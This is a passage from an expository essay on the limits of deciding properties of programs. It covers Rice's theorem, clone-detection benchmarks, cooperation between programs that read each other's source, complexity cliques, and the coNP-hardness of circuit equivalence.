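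B still has a different text after this clean-up, because relabelling can't turn splitting and merging into inserting entries one at a time. Adding rules would give more programs the same text, but by the theorem on lists, any clean-up that always finishes and gives every sorting program the same text must also give that text to some program that doesn't sort.

It is also hard to tell when a line is idle. D is A with a check added at the start, and the check never affects the output if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A rule that deleted every line that doesn't affect the output would have to delete D's check if the conjecture is true and keep it if it is false. A safe rule therefore deletes only obviously idle lines, and someone trying to get past a block list can add less obvious ones.

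### Clone detection

Software engineers face a practical version of this problem. They look for copied code, known as clones, in order to remove duplicates or to find every copy of a faulty passage. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) distinguishes four types:

- Type-1 clones differ only in layout and comments.
- Type-2 clones may also differ in names and fixed values.
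- Type-3 clones also have statements added, removed or changed.
- Type-4 clones do the same or a similar job with dissimilar text.

C is a Type-3 clone of A because of its idle line, and B is a Type-4 clone of A. D resembles a Type-3 clone of A, though it may not sort.

*SourcererCC* (2015) compares a clone detector of that name with four others on BigCloneBench, a collection of Java code from 25,000 open-source projects with millions of pairs labelled as clones. SourcererCC reports two pieces of code as clones if they share at least 70% of their words and symbols, in any order. NiCad, one of the other detectors, replaces variable names with a standard name before comparing code. The table gives each tool's recall, the percentage of the labelled pairs that it found. The last four columns divide the remaining pairs by how similar their texts are after names and layout are standardised.

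| | Type-1 | Type-2 | 90–100% similar | 70–90% | 50–70% | Under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 35,787 | 4,573 | 4,156 | 14,997 | 79,756 | 7,729,291 |
| NiCad | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| SourcererCC | 100 | 98 | 93 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| CCFinderX | 100 | 93 | 62 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| iClones | 100 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Deckard | 60 | 58 | 62 | 31 | 12 | 1 |

NiCad finds nearly every renamed or lightly edited copy and almost nothing below 70% similarity. The tools also report false matches. Three judges checked 390 of the pairs that SourcererCC reported and rejected 35 of them, including unit tests that looked alike but tested different behaviour.

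A tool that reported none of the pairs in the last column would usually have been right, so the zeros there do not show that the tools missed real clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked 406 pairs from this category by hand and found that 93% did not do a similar job. The builders of BigCloneBench had asked judges whether a piece of code performed a given task, such as copying a file, possibly as a small part of something else. They then labelled every pair of passing pieces as clones. For copying files alone, 3,084 passing pieces and six model solutions produced 4,772,505 "clone" pairs, which nobody checked as pairs.

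The tools still seem to have missed most of the real functional copies. If the same 93% applies to the 2015 data, about 7% of the pairs in the last column were genuine. NiCad's recall for that column rounds to zero, so it found less than half a per cent of the pairs. Even if every pair it found was genuine, it found at most about one in fourteen of the genuine pairs. The labels for Types 1 to 3 are not affected, because those types require only similar text.

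Detectors that learn from examples often get near-perfect scores on BigCloneBench, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul take these scores as a sign that the detectors have learned quirks of the dataset. They found 139 papers whose results are in doubt because of the dataset's bad labels.

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* that researchers usually train and test such detectors on different pairs of programs for the same tasks, so a detector that has seen many Fibonacci programs gets tested on more Fibonacci programs. They instead tested six models on tasks that were missing from the training examples. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported pairs that are real clones. The scores of the three models trained specifically to detect clones fell by 31% on average and by up to 48%. The scores of three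 general language models fell by only 3% on average, but the best of them still reached only 69% on unseen tasks. Part of the test data came from BigCloneBench, so the scores themselves are uncertain, but the size of the drop suggests that the trained detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular tasks.

Reducing one kind of error can greatly increase the other. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) used a language model to describe functions from blockchain contracts in words, and a second model to score how similar the descriptions were. Pairs scoring above 0.8 counted as clones. With one choice of second model, the method found 31% of the true clones and correctly rejected 84% of the other pairs. With another, it found 93% of the clones but rejected none of the other pairs, so it labelled almost every pair a clone.

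Newer work has not closed the gap between languages. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that general language models still do worse than models built to measure code similarity. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) warns that good scores can mislead, because some tests create non-equivalent pairs by making small changes to a program, which lets a model do well by judging similarity alone. It concludes that it is still an open question whether language models can reliably judge code that people wrote independently in different languages. Stronger models may do much better on ordinary code, but any detector that always gives a fixed answer is still subject to the theorem on lists.

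*HyClone* (2025) adds a step that does not depend on the text. After a language model has judged a pair of programs, the system runs both on the same test inputs and treats them as equivalent if their outputs agree. This can correctly classify A and B as equivalent, but it would also accept A and D, since D sorts every list short enough to test.

### Programs that cooperate with copies of themselves

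Text matching causes a similar problem in game theory, where it can make cooperation possible between selfish players. Suppose two players each choose a program to play a single round for them, and each program can read the other's text. If both programs cooperate, each player gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programs couldn't read each other's text, each player would do best to choose one that defects.

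Let $M$ be the program that obtains its own text, compares it with the opponent's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. It can obtain its own text by the recursion theorem, and it always halts because it never runs its opponent. If both players choose $M$, each gets 2. If one switches to any other program, $M$ defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

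This cooperation is fragile. Suppose the second player writes $M'$, which follows the same rule as $M$ but has different variable names. Each program compares its opponent's text with its own, finds no match, and defects, so each player gets 1 instead of 2.

A padded copy of $M$ does even worse. By the padding lemma, there is a program $P$ that computes the same function as $M$ but has a different text. $M$ cooperates when it reads its own text, so $P$ also cooperates when it reads $M$'s text. But $M$ defects when it reads $P$'s text, because the two texts don't match. $P$ gets 0 and $M$ gets 3, although both programs would make the same move against every opponent.

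The players could agree on a clean-up and have their programs compare the cleaned texts. This would restore cooperation between $M$ and copies with different names, but only for edits that the clean-up undoes, and only if both players write in the same language. A faulty clean-up might also give a program that always defects the same cleaned text as one that cooperates. Instead of matching texts, other programs cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate, so the two texts can be quite different.

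## Does it help to value how the function is computed?

A natural way to resolve the dilemma is to value programs that compute the right function with a similar amount of work. This treats C like A, since C's idle line adds only one step to each run. It separates both from B, which can make far more comparisons on a long list.

Rice's theorem does not cover the criterion "same function and similar work", because the criterion is not extensional. Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, use equivalence relations, which divide programs into classes whose members count as the same. One relation is finer than another if it only splits the other's classes further. Textual identity, which puts every program in its own class, is the finest relation and is decidable. Rice's theorem covers the relation "computes the same function" and every coarser one.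 However we merge its classes, no resulting class is decidable unless it contains all programs. "Same function and similar work" is finer than "same function" and coarser than textual identity, so its status needs a separate proof.

### Complexity cliques

To say what "similar work" means, we need a measure of work. Manuel Blum gave a general definition in 1967. A Blum complexity measure assigns to each program $p$ and input $y$ a number $\Phi_p(y)$, such that:

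1. $\Phi_p(y)$ is defined exactly when $p$ halts on $y$.
2. Some procedure decides, for any $p$, $y$ and $m$, whether $\Phi_p(y) = m$.

The number of steps is such a measure, because we can run $p$ for $m$ steps and see whether it stops at exactly the last one. The number of memory cells used is another, if we leave it undefined for runs that never end. The program's output fails the second condition, because we can't decide in general whether a program that is still running will eventually return $m$.

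Two programs have similar complexity if there is a constant $k$ such that, on all but finitely many inputs, neither program's complexity is more than $k$ times the other's. Andrea Asperti used this in 2008 to define a complexity clique. As Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) present it in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, a set $C$ of programs is a clique if, whenever it contains $p$, it also contains every program that computes the same function as $p$ with similar complexity. The usual complexity classes would not have suited his purpose because they are sets of functions, so they don't distinguish between programs that compute the same function. For example, the sorting function is in the class of polynomial-time functions because some program sorts in polynomial time, even though another sorting program might waste $2^n$ steps on every list of length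 $n$.

> **Asperti's theorem.** If a complexity clique contains some but not all programs, no procedure decides membership in it.

The proof adds one check to the halting reduction for Rice's theorem. Let $N$ be a program that never halts, suppose $N$ is outside the clique $C$, and pick a program $p$ in $C$. Given any program $M$ and input $x$, let $r$ be the program "run $M$ on $x$, then do what $p$ does".

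1. Suppose $M$ halts on $x$ after $s$ steps. Then $r$ computes the same function as $p$, and on an input $y$ it takes $s + \Phi_p(y)$ steps, plus perhaps a few to pass from one part to the other.
2. The number $s$ does not depend on $y$, because $M$ always runs on the same $x$. If the passage takes $c$ steps, the total is at most $(s + c + 1) \cdot \Phi_p(y)$, since every run takes at least one step.
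3. So $r$ has similar cost to $p$, with $k = s + c + 1$, and belongs to $C$.
4. Suppose instead that $M$ never halts on $x$. Then $r$ never halts on any input, so it has the same function as $N$ and, like $N$, no defined cost anywhere. It is outside $C$.

A procedure that decides $C$ would therefore decide whether $M$ halts on $x$. If $N$ is in $C$, we pick $p$ outside $C$, and the answers are reversed. The constant $k$ may be extremely large, but the definition of similar cost allows a constant of any size. The argument needs only that the cost of running one program after another is about the sum of their costs. For memory, the cost is about the larger of the two instead, and the rest of the proof is the same.

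Program E has the form of $r$. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, E's search takes the same number of steps on every list, so E belongs to every clique that contains A. If the conjecture is true, E never returns anything. Requiring similar complexity therefore doesn't change how E is classified.

Valuing how the function is computed does help with D. Suppose D tests numbers for primality by trial division. To find two primes that add up to $m$, it must confirm one that is at least $m/2$, which takes about $\sqrt{m/2}$ divisions. Over all the even numbers up to $n$ this adds up to at least about $0.23 \cdot n^{1.5}$ divisions, which grows faster than merge sort's $n \log n$. An agent that wants merge sort's speed can therefore reject D without knowing whether the conjecture is true. But a variant of D that checks only the even numbers up to $\log_2 n$ does so little extra work that its running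 time is similar to A's. This variant sorts every list if and only if the conjecture is true, so the agent again needs to know whether the conjecture is true to decide whether to reject it.

### Polynomial time

Baldan and colleagues give three examples of undecidable sets that involve sorting or its usual running time. The first contains the sorting programs whose running time grows like $n \log n$, which include merge sort but not insertion sort. The second contains all programs, whatever they compute, whose running time grows no faster than $n \log n$. The third contains all programs whose running time grows at least that fast.

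Asperti's results also have a corollary about polynomial time, meaning a running time of at most some fixed power of the input's length, up to a constant factor. No procedure can even confirm every program that runs in polynomial time. To see why, take any $M$ and $x$ and write a program that does the following with a list of length $n$:

1. Run $M$ on $x$ for $n$ steps.
2. If $M$ has halted by then, count to $2^n$.
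3. Sort the list as A does.

This program sorts every list, whatever $M$ does. It runs in polynomial time if and only if $M$ never halts on $x$, so a procedure that confirmed every polynomial-time program would confirm every case in which $M$ never halts on $x$, which is impossible. If we change the second instruction so that the program counts to $2^n$ when $M$ has *not* halted, it runs in polynomial time if and only if $M$ does halt. So no procedure can confirm every program that doesn't run in polynomial time either. An agent that has a proof that a program sorts may still be unable to find out whether it runs in polynomial time.

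The same construction works for any clique that treats two programs for one function differently because of the resources they use. Suppose $p$ is in the clique and $q$ is outside it, although they compute the same function and both read their whole input. We can build a program that runs $M$ on $x$ for as many steps as the program's own input has symbols, then does what $q$ does if $M$ has halted and what $p$ does otherwise. This program computes the same function either way. If $M$ never halts, the program uses similar resources to $p$, so it is in the clique. If $M$ halts, the program behaves like $q$ on all but finitely many inputs, so it is outside. The clique is therefore not semi-decidable.

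This is worse for an agent than valuing the function alone, where a search can at least confirm some properties. If the agent adds a condition on growth that distinguishes between programs for the same function, it cannot even confirm every program that qualifies.

### Accepting every program for one function

An agent's criterion can treat different functions differently. For example, it might accept every sorting program, reject every program that never halts, and judge every other program by its text. Such a criterion is neither extensional nor a clique, but Moyen and Simonsen proved in 2019 that it is still undecidable.

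> **Moyen and Simonsen's theorem.** Suppose a set contains every program for some function $f$, and its complement contains every program for some function $g$. Then the set is undecidable.

A variant of the self-reading program $K$ proves this. If $R$ decided the set, a program could run $R$ on its own text, then compute $g$ if $R$ answers yes and $f$ if $R$ answers no. $R$ would be wrong in both cases. The proof requires no assumption about programs for other functions.

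This also limits valuations that depend on both a program's function and its text. Suppose an agent gives each sorting program a value between 1 and 2, depending on how elegantly it is written, gives every program that never halts a value between $-1$ and 0, and values all other programs in any way it likes. No procedure can compute this valuation, or even estimate it with an error always below ½. Such an estimate would be above ½ for every sorting program and below ½ for every program that never halts, so comparing it with ½ would decide a set of the kind the theorem rules out.

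The theorem also limits tests that err on the side of caution. Suppose an agent wants to block every program that computes a harmful function $f$ and accepts some false alarms. If its test always halts and never misses a program for $f$, the blocked set is decidable and contains every program for $f$. By the theorem, the allowed programs cannot then include every program for any computable function $g$, so the test blocks at least one program for each computable function. In fact it blocks infinitely many for each, because if there were only finitely many, a table of exceptions could unblock them and the corrected test would contradict the theorem. The agent will therefore block infinitely many programs that only sort, infinitely many that add 1 to a number, and infinitely many that run forever without returning anything.

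Moyen and Simonsen also extended the theorem to equivalences between programs other than computing the same function. Their method uses an "intricated switching family". For two programs $a$ and $b$, each program $z$ gives a new program: "run $z$ on the input 0; if it returns 0, do what $a$ does; if it returns 1, do what $b$ does; otherwise run forever". No decidable set contains every program that returns 0 on the input 0 and none that returns 1, because a program could check whether its own text is in the set, then return 1 if it is and 0 if not.

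Take any notion of sameness, and suppose that a decidable set contains every program that counts as the same as $a$ and none that counts as the same as $b$. Applying the set's test to the new program would separate the programs $z$ that return 0 from those that return 1, which we have just seen no test can do. The argument works whenever the new program counts as the same as $a$ if $z$ returns 0 and the same as $b$ if $z$ returns 1, however long $z$ takes. Sameness of function meets this condition, and so does the relation behind Asperti's cliques. Baldan and colleagues proved a converse, that a switching family exists if every set containing one whole class and nothing from another is undecidable.

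### Abstract semantics

In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) ask which aspects of a computation lead to such results. They define an abstract semantics as a rule that gives each program a meaning, which is a function on its inputs, and a rule for when two meanings count as the same. The meaning might be the function the program computes, its number of steps on each input, or both, as in Asperti's cliques. Their theorem applies to every abstract semantics that meets two conditions.

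The first condition is that the work of preparing an input must not count toward a program's meaning. Suppose a program $a$ takes two inputs, and another program $b$ computes the first of them from some fixed data. There must be a mechanical way to write a single program that runs $b$ on the data and then continues as $a$ does. This program must have the same meaning as $a$ would have if it were given the result of $b$ directly. If $b$ never halts on the data, the combined program must have the same meaning as a function that is undefined everywhere.

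The second condition is that one program, an interpreter, can run every other program from its text and preserve its meaning. For running time up to a constant factor, the interpreter must slow each program down by a factor that may depend on the program but not on its input. Baldan and colleagues take it as known that single-tape Turing machines have such an interpreter, though they could find no proof to cite, and they report that multi-tape machines seem not to. Asperti's theorem does not depend on this condition, since the halting reduction needs no interpreter. Baldan and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that requires, instead of an interpreter, a way of writing "if the first input is this, do that".

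> **Theorem (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang).** If an abstract semantics meets both conditions, then every set that contains all programs with one meaning and no programs with another is undecidable.

The proof again uses a program that obtains its own text, runs the supposed test on it and then does the opposite of what the result indicates. The first condition ensures that obtaining and testing the text do not affect the program's meaning. The second ensures that the program can carry out either alternative by interpreting that alternative's text without changing its meaning.

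A decidable test that accepts every program with a given meaning therefore has infinitely many false positives, including some for each other possible meaning. Baldan and colleagues apply this to a checker that certifies programs whose running time grows at least as fast as $n^3$. If the checker always halts and never certifies a program wrongly, it must refuse some programs that take exponential time. So a refusal gives no certain information about a program's running time.

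Their results also apply if an agent values a computation for a state it passes through, regardless of its output. Baldan and colleagues consider flow charts that can only set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, copy a variable and add 1, and test whether a variable equals another variable or a fixed number. Even for these, no procedure can always tell whether a given variable can hold a given value when the computation reaches a given point.

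### Work that comes before the program

All of these proofs start by putting an unrelated computation, which may never end, in front of a program. If the computation ends, its presence does not change the result of applying the criterion. Adapting Brossard's two-program proof of Rice's theorem gives a general statement.

> A criterion for programs is undecidable if three conditions hold. First, some program $p$ meets it and some program $q$ does not. Second, running any halting computation before $p$ or $q$ does not change whether the program meets the criterion. Third, if the computation that runs first never halts, whether the combined program meets the criterion does not depend on which program comes after it.

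If we put the run of $M$ on $x$ in front of both programs, their verdicts differ exactly if $M$ halts.

The last assumption holds for every criterion that ignores code that never runs. The statement involves neither functions nor running times, so it covers criteria much finer than cliques. Suppose an agent values merge sort itself, carried out comparison by comparison as in A, and accepts any program that eventually does this, whatever it does first. The agent would reject B, regardless of how fast B is compared with A. But it would have to accept E if Goldbach's conjecture is false and reject E if the conjecture is true. Looking more closely at the method does not help with E, because the difficulty is telling whether the method ever starts.

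An agent that values computations as such cannot easily give up the assumption about computations that halt. If a pain depends on whether a certain computation runs, what the machine did the day before seems irrelevant. An agent can avoid the conclusion by caring about delay. For example, if it gives no value to sorting that begins after the first $10^{18}$ steps, it can reject E today. The conjecture holds at least up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, so E must make about $2 \times 10^{18}$ checks before it sorts anything, which would take more than 60 years at a billion checks a second. But the agent then has to accept that a pain that starts one step after the deadline does not matter.

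### Criteria that escape

A criterion can escape this argument if some halting computations change its verdict. For example, we can decide whether a program sorts the list 3, 1, 2 within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps, and a delay of 1,001 steps turns a yes into a no. Questions about the resources a program uses on one given input are also decidable if they name a limit. "Does $p$ halt on $y$ after exactly $m$ steps?" is decidable for every $p$, $y$ and $m$ by Blum's second condition, while "does $p$ halt on $y$ after some number of steps?" is the halting problem.

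A criterion with limits of this kind can still depend on the method. For example, a test can run a program for at most a million steps on every ordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$, for each $n$ up to 10, which makes 4,037,913 lists. It accepts the program if the program always returns the sorted list and compares the same pairs of entries as A in the same order. This test always finishes. It accepts C, since the idle line and the new names change no comparisons, and it rejects B, which compares different pairs, and E, which runs out of time. But it also accepts D, whose extra checks do not compare entries, and it would accept a program that copies A on lists of up to ten entries and returns longer ones unsorted.

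Some questions about all inputs are decidable too. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) shows for which time limits a procedure can check that a Turing machine stays within the limit on every input. A machine that takes at most 5 steps can read at most 5 symbols, so its behaviour on short inputs determines its behaviour on all others. In other cases, the answer depends on how many tapes, or strips of memory, the machine has. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

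| Does the machine always halt within... | One tape | Several tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | decidable | decidable |
| $n + 1$ steps | decidable | undecidable |
| $100n + 1$ steps | decidable | undecidable |
| $n^2 + 1$ steps | undecidable | undecidable |
| some constant number of steps | undecidable | undecidable |
| some polynomial number of steps | undecidable | undecidable |

For one-tape machines, the boundary between the time limits we can check and those we can't lies at $n \log n$. Below it, Gajser gives a procedure for checking every reasonably well-behaved limit. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013) extends the linear case to machines that may have a choice of next steps, and shows that it is enough to test them on sufficiently short inputs. But a one-tape machine that keeps below $n \log n$ can answer only the yes-or-no questions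 that a finite automaton can answer. For instance, it cannot check whether one list is a rearrangement of another, since it would have to remember the first list. A one-tape machine that keeps within a limit we can check is therefore too weak for most computations an agent would care about.

The limit must also be explicit. Consider a machine that, on an input of length $n$, runs $M$ on $x$ for up to $n$ steps and stops early if $M$ halts. Its running time stays below some constant exactly if $M$ halts on $x$. So an agent can check whether a program takes at most 5 steps, but not whether it takes at most some fixed number of steps, even though the second condition is more lenient.

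Rice's theorem also doesn't cover features of a program's text, such as its length, how many loops it contains and whether it includes a given line. These are all decidable. Putting a computation in front of the program can change each of them, but so can trivial rewrites.

### Undecidable for other reasons

A criterion that these theorems don't cover may still be undecidable. Moyen and Simonsen point out that there are uncountably many properties of programs, because every set of programs is a property. There are only countably many decision procedures, so most properties are undecidable whether or not such a theorem covers them.

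Baldan and colleagues note that their framework hardly applies to properties of exact running time, such as "halts after exactly $n^2 + 2$ steps", since any added work changes the count. They leave open whether one can prove a general result. Gajser's construction shows that at least some of these properties are undecidable. A machine with several tapes uses the input tape only as a clock, moving along by one symbol at each step, while it runs $M$ on another tape. Because $M$ runs alongside the clock, it adds no steps. If the machine reaches the end of the input before $M$ halts, it stops, having taken exactly $n + 1$ steps. If $M$ halts first, the machine loops forever. It therefore halts after exactly $n + 1$ steps on every input if and only if $M$ never halts. The same argument, with a clock that runs for exactly $n^2 + 2$ steps, covers the example from Baldan and colleagues.

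Baldan and colleagues also give the number of different variables a program uses while running on a given input as an example that fails their first condition. Every program has finitely many variables, so this number is defined even if the program never halts. To meet the condition, a program whose preparation never ends would need the same meaning as a function that is undefined everywhere, which is impossible because the count is always defined.

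Their theorem therefore does not apply, yet no procedure can compute this number. Given any $M$ with $k$ variables, we can write a program that first uses each of them once, then runs $M$ on $x$, and finally sets one new variable to zero. The program uses $k + 1$ variables if $M$ halts on $x$ and $k$ if it does not. So it is undecidable whether a program uses more than $k$ variables on a given input, though if it does, we can confirm this by running the program and counting.

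## What changes when every program must finish in a set time?

Most of the proofs so far put a computation that may never end inside a program. A physical agent cannot run anything forever, so it could use only clocked programs, which stop at a built-in time limit. To clock a program $p$, choose a limit, for example $1000(n^3 + 1)$ steps on an input of length $n$, and write a new program that runs $p$ while counting its steps. If $p$ halts within the limit, the new program returns $p$'s output. Otherwise it stops and returns the empty list. Every clocked program is total, and anyone can read its limit from its text.

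A clock can change the function that a program computes. It does not change the function computed by A, or by D, whose checks take fewer than $n^{2.5}$ divisions. But on the list 2, 1, the clocked E runs for fewer than a million steps, far too few to reach a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It therefore returns the empty list, so it is not a sorting program even if the conjecture is false.

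### One input and all inputs

We can run a clocked program, like any total program, to settle the extensional question of whether it returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. Rice's theorem as stated is therefore false for clocked programs. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that it is also false for primitive recursive functions, whose programs use only loops with preset limits.

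Even with a time limit, checking what a program does can take a long time. Suppose a procedure $R$ always answers, within a million steps, whether a program returns 1, 2, 3 on a given input within a billion steps. We can write a program that obtains its own text, runs $R$ on it, and returns 3, 2, 1 if $R$ answers yes and 1, 2, 3 if $R$ answers no. This program needs only $R$'s million steps plus the time to copy its own text, so it finishes within the limit unless $R$'s text is enormous, and $R$'s answer about it is wrong. An agent therefore cannot correctly judge every program that runs much longer than the agent does, even on a single input.

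Whether a clocked program sorts every list remains undecidable, because the variation on D that sorts every list exactly when $M$ never halts on $x$ finishes within the time limit. But if a clocked program fails to sort some list, we can now find the failure by testing the lists one by one, since each test finishes. The same search finds any difference between two clocked programs. For ordinary programs, no search can confirm every such failure or difference.

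Matos gives another example of this drop in difficulty, the question of whether a function has exactly one output value. If a primitive recursive function has more than one, a search will eventually find two inputs with different outputs. For programs in general, the answer is also no when the program never returns anything, and no search can confirm that in every case.

### What the text adds to the answers

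Some properties of a program's function can be decided by means other than running the program on a few inputs. *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (Hoyrup, 2016) completely describes the decidable properties for restricted languages of this kind, in which every program halts. They are all combinations of two basic types. One is that the function takes certain values on finitely many inputs. The other is that every finite part of the function can be compressed to some extent, meaning that a short program in the language reproduces it. An earlier note, *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, explains that the deciding procedure may be any ordinary program, including one outside the restricted language.

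A property of the compression type can look as though it requires checking infinitely many inputs. Suppose clocked programs are texts in an alphabet of 100 characters, and that some clocked program of $c$ characters returns 0 on every input. Consider this property of a function:

> For every $n$, some clocked program of at most $c + \log_2(n+1)$ characters agrees with the function on the first $n$ inputs.

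We can decide whether the function computed by a program $p$ of $L$ characters has this property. When $c + \log_2(n+1) \ge L$, the program $p$ is itself short enough to meet the condition. Only finitely many smaller values of $n$ remain, and for each of them we can run every sufficiently short clocked program on the first $n$ inputs and compare its outputs with those of $p$.

Someone who can only choose inputs and see the program's outputs cannot decide this. Suppose the first $N$ answers are all 0. The function may be 0 everywhere, and then it has the property. But there are $2^m$ ways to continue with zeros and ones on the next $m$ inputs, and the number of sufficiently short programs grows only like a fixed power of $m$. So for large $m$, some continuation has no short program. A clocked program that stores this continuation in a table gives the same first $N$ answers and lacks the property.

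The only fact about $p$'s text that the decision used was its length. This is true in general. Suppose a procedure $R$ decides some extensional property of clocked programs, and we can query an unknown program whose text we know to have at most $s$ characters. We can then decide the property as follows:

1. List all clocked programs of at most $s$ characters and record $R$'s verdict on each.
2. Query the unknown program on one input after another, and strike out every listed program that gives a different answer.
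3. Stop when all the remaining programs have the same verdict, and return that verdict.

Every program on the list that computes a different function from the unknown program eventually drops out. The rest compute the same function, so they share its verdict. Anything we can learn about a clocked program's function from its text, we can therefore also learn from queries and a limit on its length. However, the list has more than $10^{100}$ entries for texts of up to 50 characters.

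### Inputs of fixed length

An agent may care only about inputs up to some size. For inputs of exactly $n$ bits, we can turn a clocked program into a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates with $n$ input bits. The number of gates is at most polynomial in the time limit. We can decide whether two circuits compute the same function by trying all $2^n$ possible inputs. The table shows how long it would take to check a sorting program against A this way, at a billionth of a second per input.

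| Lists | Input bits | Inputs to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 entries of 8 bits | 32 | $4.3 \times 10^9$ | 4.3 seconds |
| 8 entries of 8 bits | 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years |
| 16 entries of 8 bits | 128 | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ years |

Knowing how a program works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A comparator network sorts by a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the entries in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. If such a network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts every list. Suppose it returns some list with an entry $a$ ahead of a smaller entry. Replace every entry that is at least $a$ with 1 and every other entry with 0. The network moves the new entries as it moved the old ones, except for swaps between equal entries, which make no difference. It therefore returns a 1 ahead of a 0,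 so it fails to sort a list of zeros and ones. For 16 entries, 65,536 tests are therefore enough, instead of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in the table. A is not a comparator network, because the entries it compares depend on the results of earlier comparisons.

We can't make this saving if we can only query the circuit. Even if it has returned 0 on every input we have tried, it may return 1 on another, and we can rule this out only by trying them all. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) recall in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that, for a circuit with $n$ input bits, even a method that makes random choices needs time proportional to $2^n$, and a quantum computer needs time proportional to $2^{n/2}$. For 128 bits, $2^{n/2}$ is still about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

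### Why circuit equivalence is coNP-complete

The agent usually has the circuit as well as its outputs, and might find a faster method by studying the gates. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that such a method exists for all circuits. A question is in the class P if a procedure can answer it in polynomial time. It is in NP if every yes has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that we can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no has one. The question of whether two circuits compute the same function is in coNP, because an input on which they differ is a certificate for a no.

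The question is also coNP-complete, so every question in coNP translates into it in polynomial time. For any instance of such a question, the procedure that checks certificates for a no answer can be written as a circuit, with the instance built in and the certificate as its input. The answer is yes exactly if no certificate works, meaning that the circuit computes the same function as one that always outputs 0. A fast test of circuit equivalence would therefore answer every question in coNP quickly, and every question in NP too, by swapping yes and no.

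Deciding whether a circuit sorts is just as hard as deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Given any circuit $C$ with $n$ input bits, we can build a circuit that sorts its input but flips one bit of the result if $C$ outputs 1 on that input. The new circuit sorts every list if and only if $C$ never outputs 1. This is the "run $M$, then sort" construction again, with a search through $2^n$ inputs in place of a computation that may never end.

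For example, let $C$ output 1 if its input, read as a 128-bit key, starts with a given string of bits and encrypts a known message to an intercepted ciphertext. Someone with a fast test for whether a circuit sorts could find the key. They would first set the given string to 0 and test the circuit built from $C$. If it doesn't sort, some matching key starts with 0, and otherwise the key starts with 1. Another 127 tests would give the remaining bits.

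Circuit equivalence can be decided in polynomial time if and only if P = NP, and most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of Impagliazzo and Paturi is a stronger assumption. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), a majority of researchers believe it, and it implies that deciding whether a circuit with $n$ input bits ever outputs 1 takes $2^{\alpha n}$ steps for some $\alpha > 0$. But the hypothesis does not specify $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, $2^{\alpha n}$ would be less than 3 for 128-bit inputs, so it does not guarantee that any particular check takes many steps.

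### Counting properties

Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial extensional property, and theorists have looked for an equally general result about circuits. Replacing "undecidable" with "not decidable in polynomial time" gives a false statement, because we can check whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zero input by running it once.

Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan restricted the claim to counting properties, which depend only on how many of the $2^n$ inputs make the circuit output 1. They proved that every counting property that holds for some counts but not others is UP-hard, meaning that a fast test for it would give fast answers to every question in UP. UP contains the NP questions where each yes answer has exactly one certificate.

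If a property holds for some numbers and fails for others, there is a number $\ell$ such that it holds for exactly one of $\ell$ and $\ell + 1$. Given a circuit $C$ that outputs 1 on at most one input, we can build a larger circuit that also outputs 1 on $\ell$ extra inputs. The larger circuit outputs 1 on $\ell$ inputs if $C$ never outputs 1 and on $\ell + 1$ if it does, so we can find out whether $C$ ever outputs 1 by testing whether that number has the property.

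Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, extended this to questions whose yes answers have up to some constant number of certificates. They also recall two stronger hardness results. A property that holds for at least one but only finitely many numbers is coNP-hard, and a property that fails for at least one but only finitely many is NP-hard. They proved that a property that holds for infinitely many numbers and fails for infinitely many is hard for the class SPP, provided that a polynomial-time procedure can keep producing examples of both kinds. They showed that extending SPP-hardness to all counting properties would have consequences that most theorists think unlikely.

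Computing a valued function $f$ is not usually a counting property, but we can turn it into one. Suppose $f$ outputs a single bit and $F$ is a circuit for it. Given a circuit $C$, we can build a new circuit that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs where $C$ and $F$ differ. $C$ computes $f$ if and only if the new circuit's count is 0, and deciding whether a circuit has count 0 is coNP-hard.

### The black-box hypothesis

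Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, looked for a more general replacement. The property "outputs 0 on the all-zero input" is easy, but one query is enough to decide it, so the text of the circuit gives no advantage. They conjectured that this holds for every easy property:

> **Black-box hypothesis.** If a randomised polynomial-time procedure decides an extensional property of circuits from their descriptions, then another such procedure decides it given only query access to the circuit, its number of inputs and an upper bound on its size.

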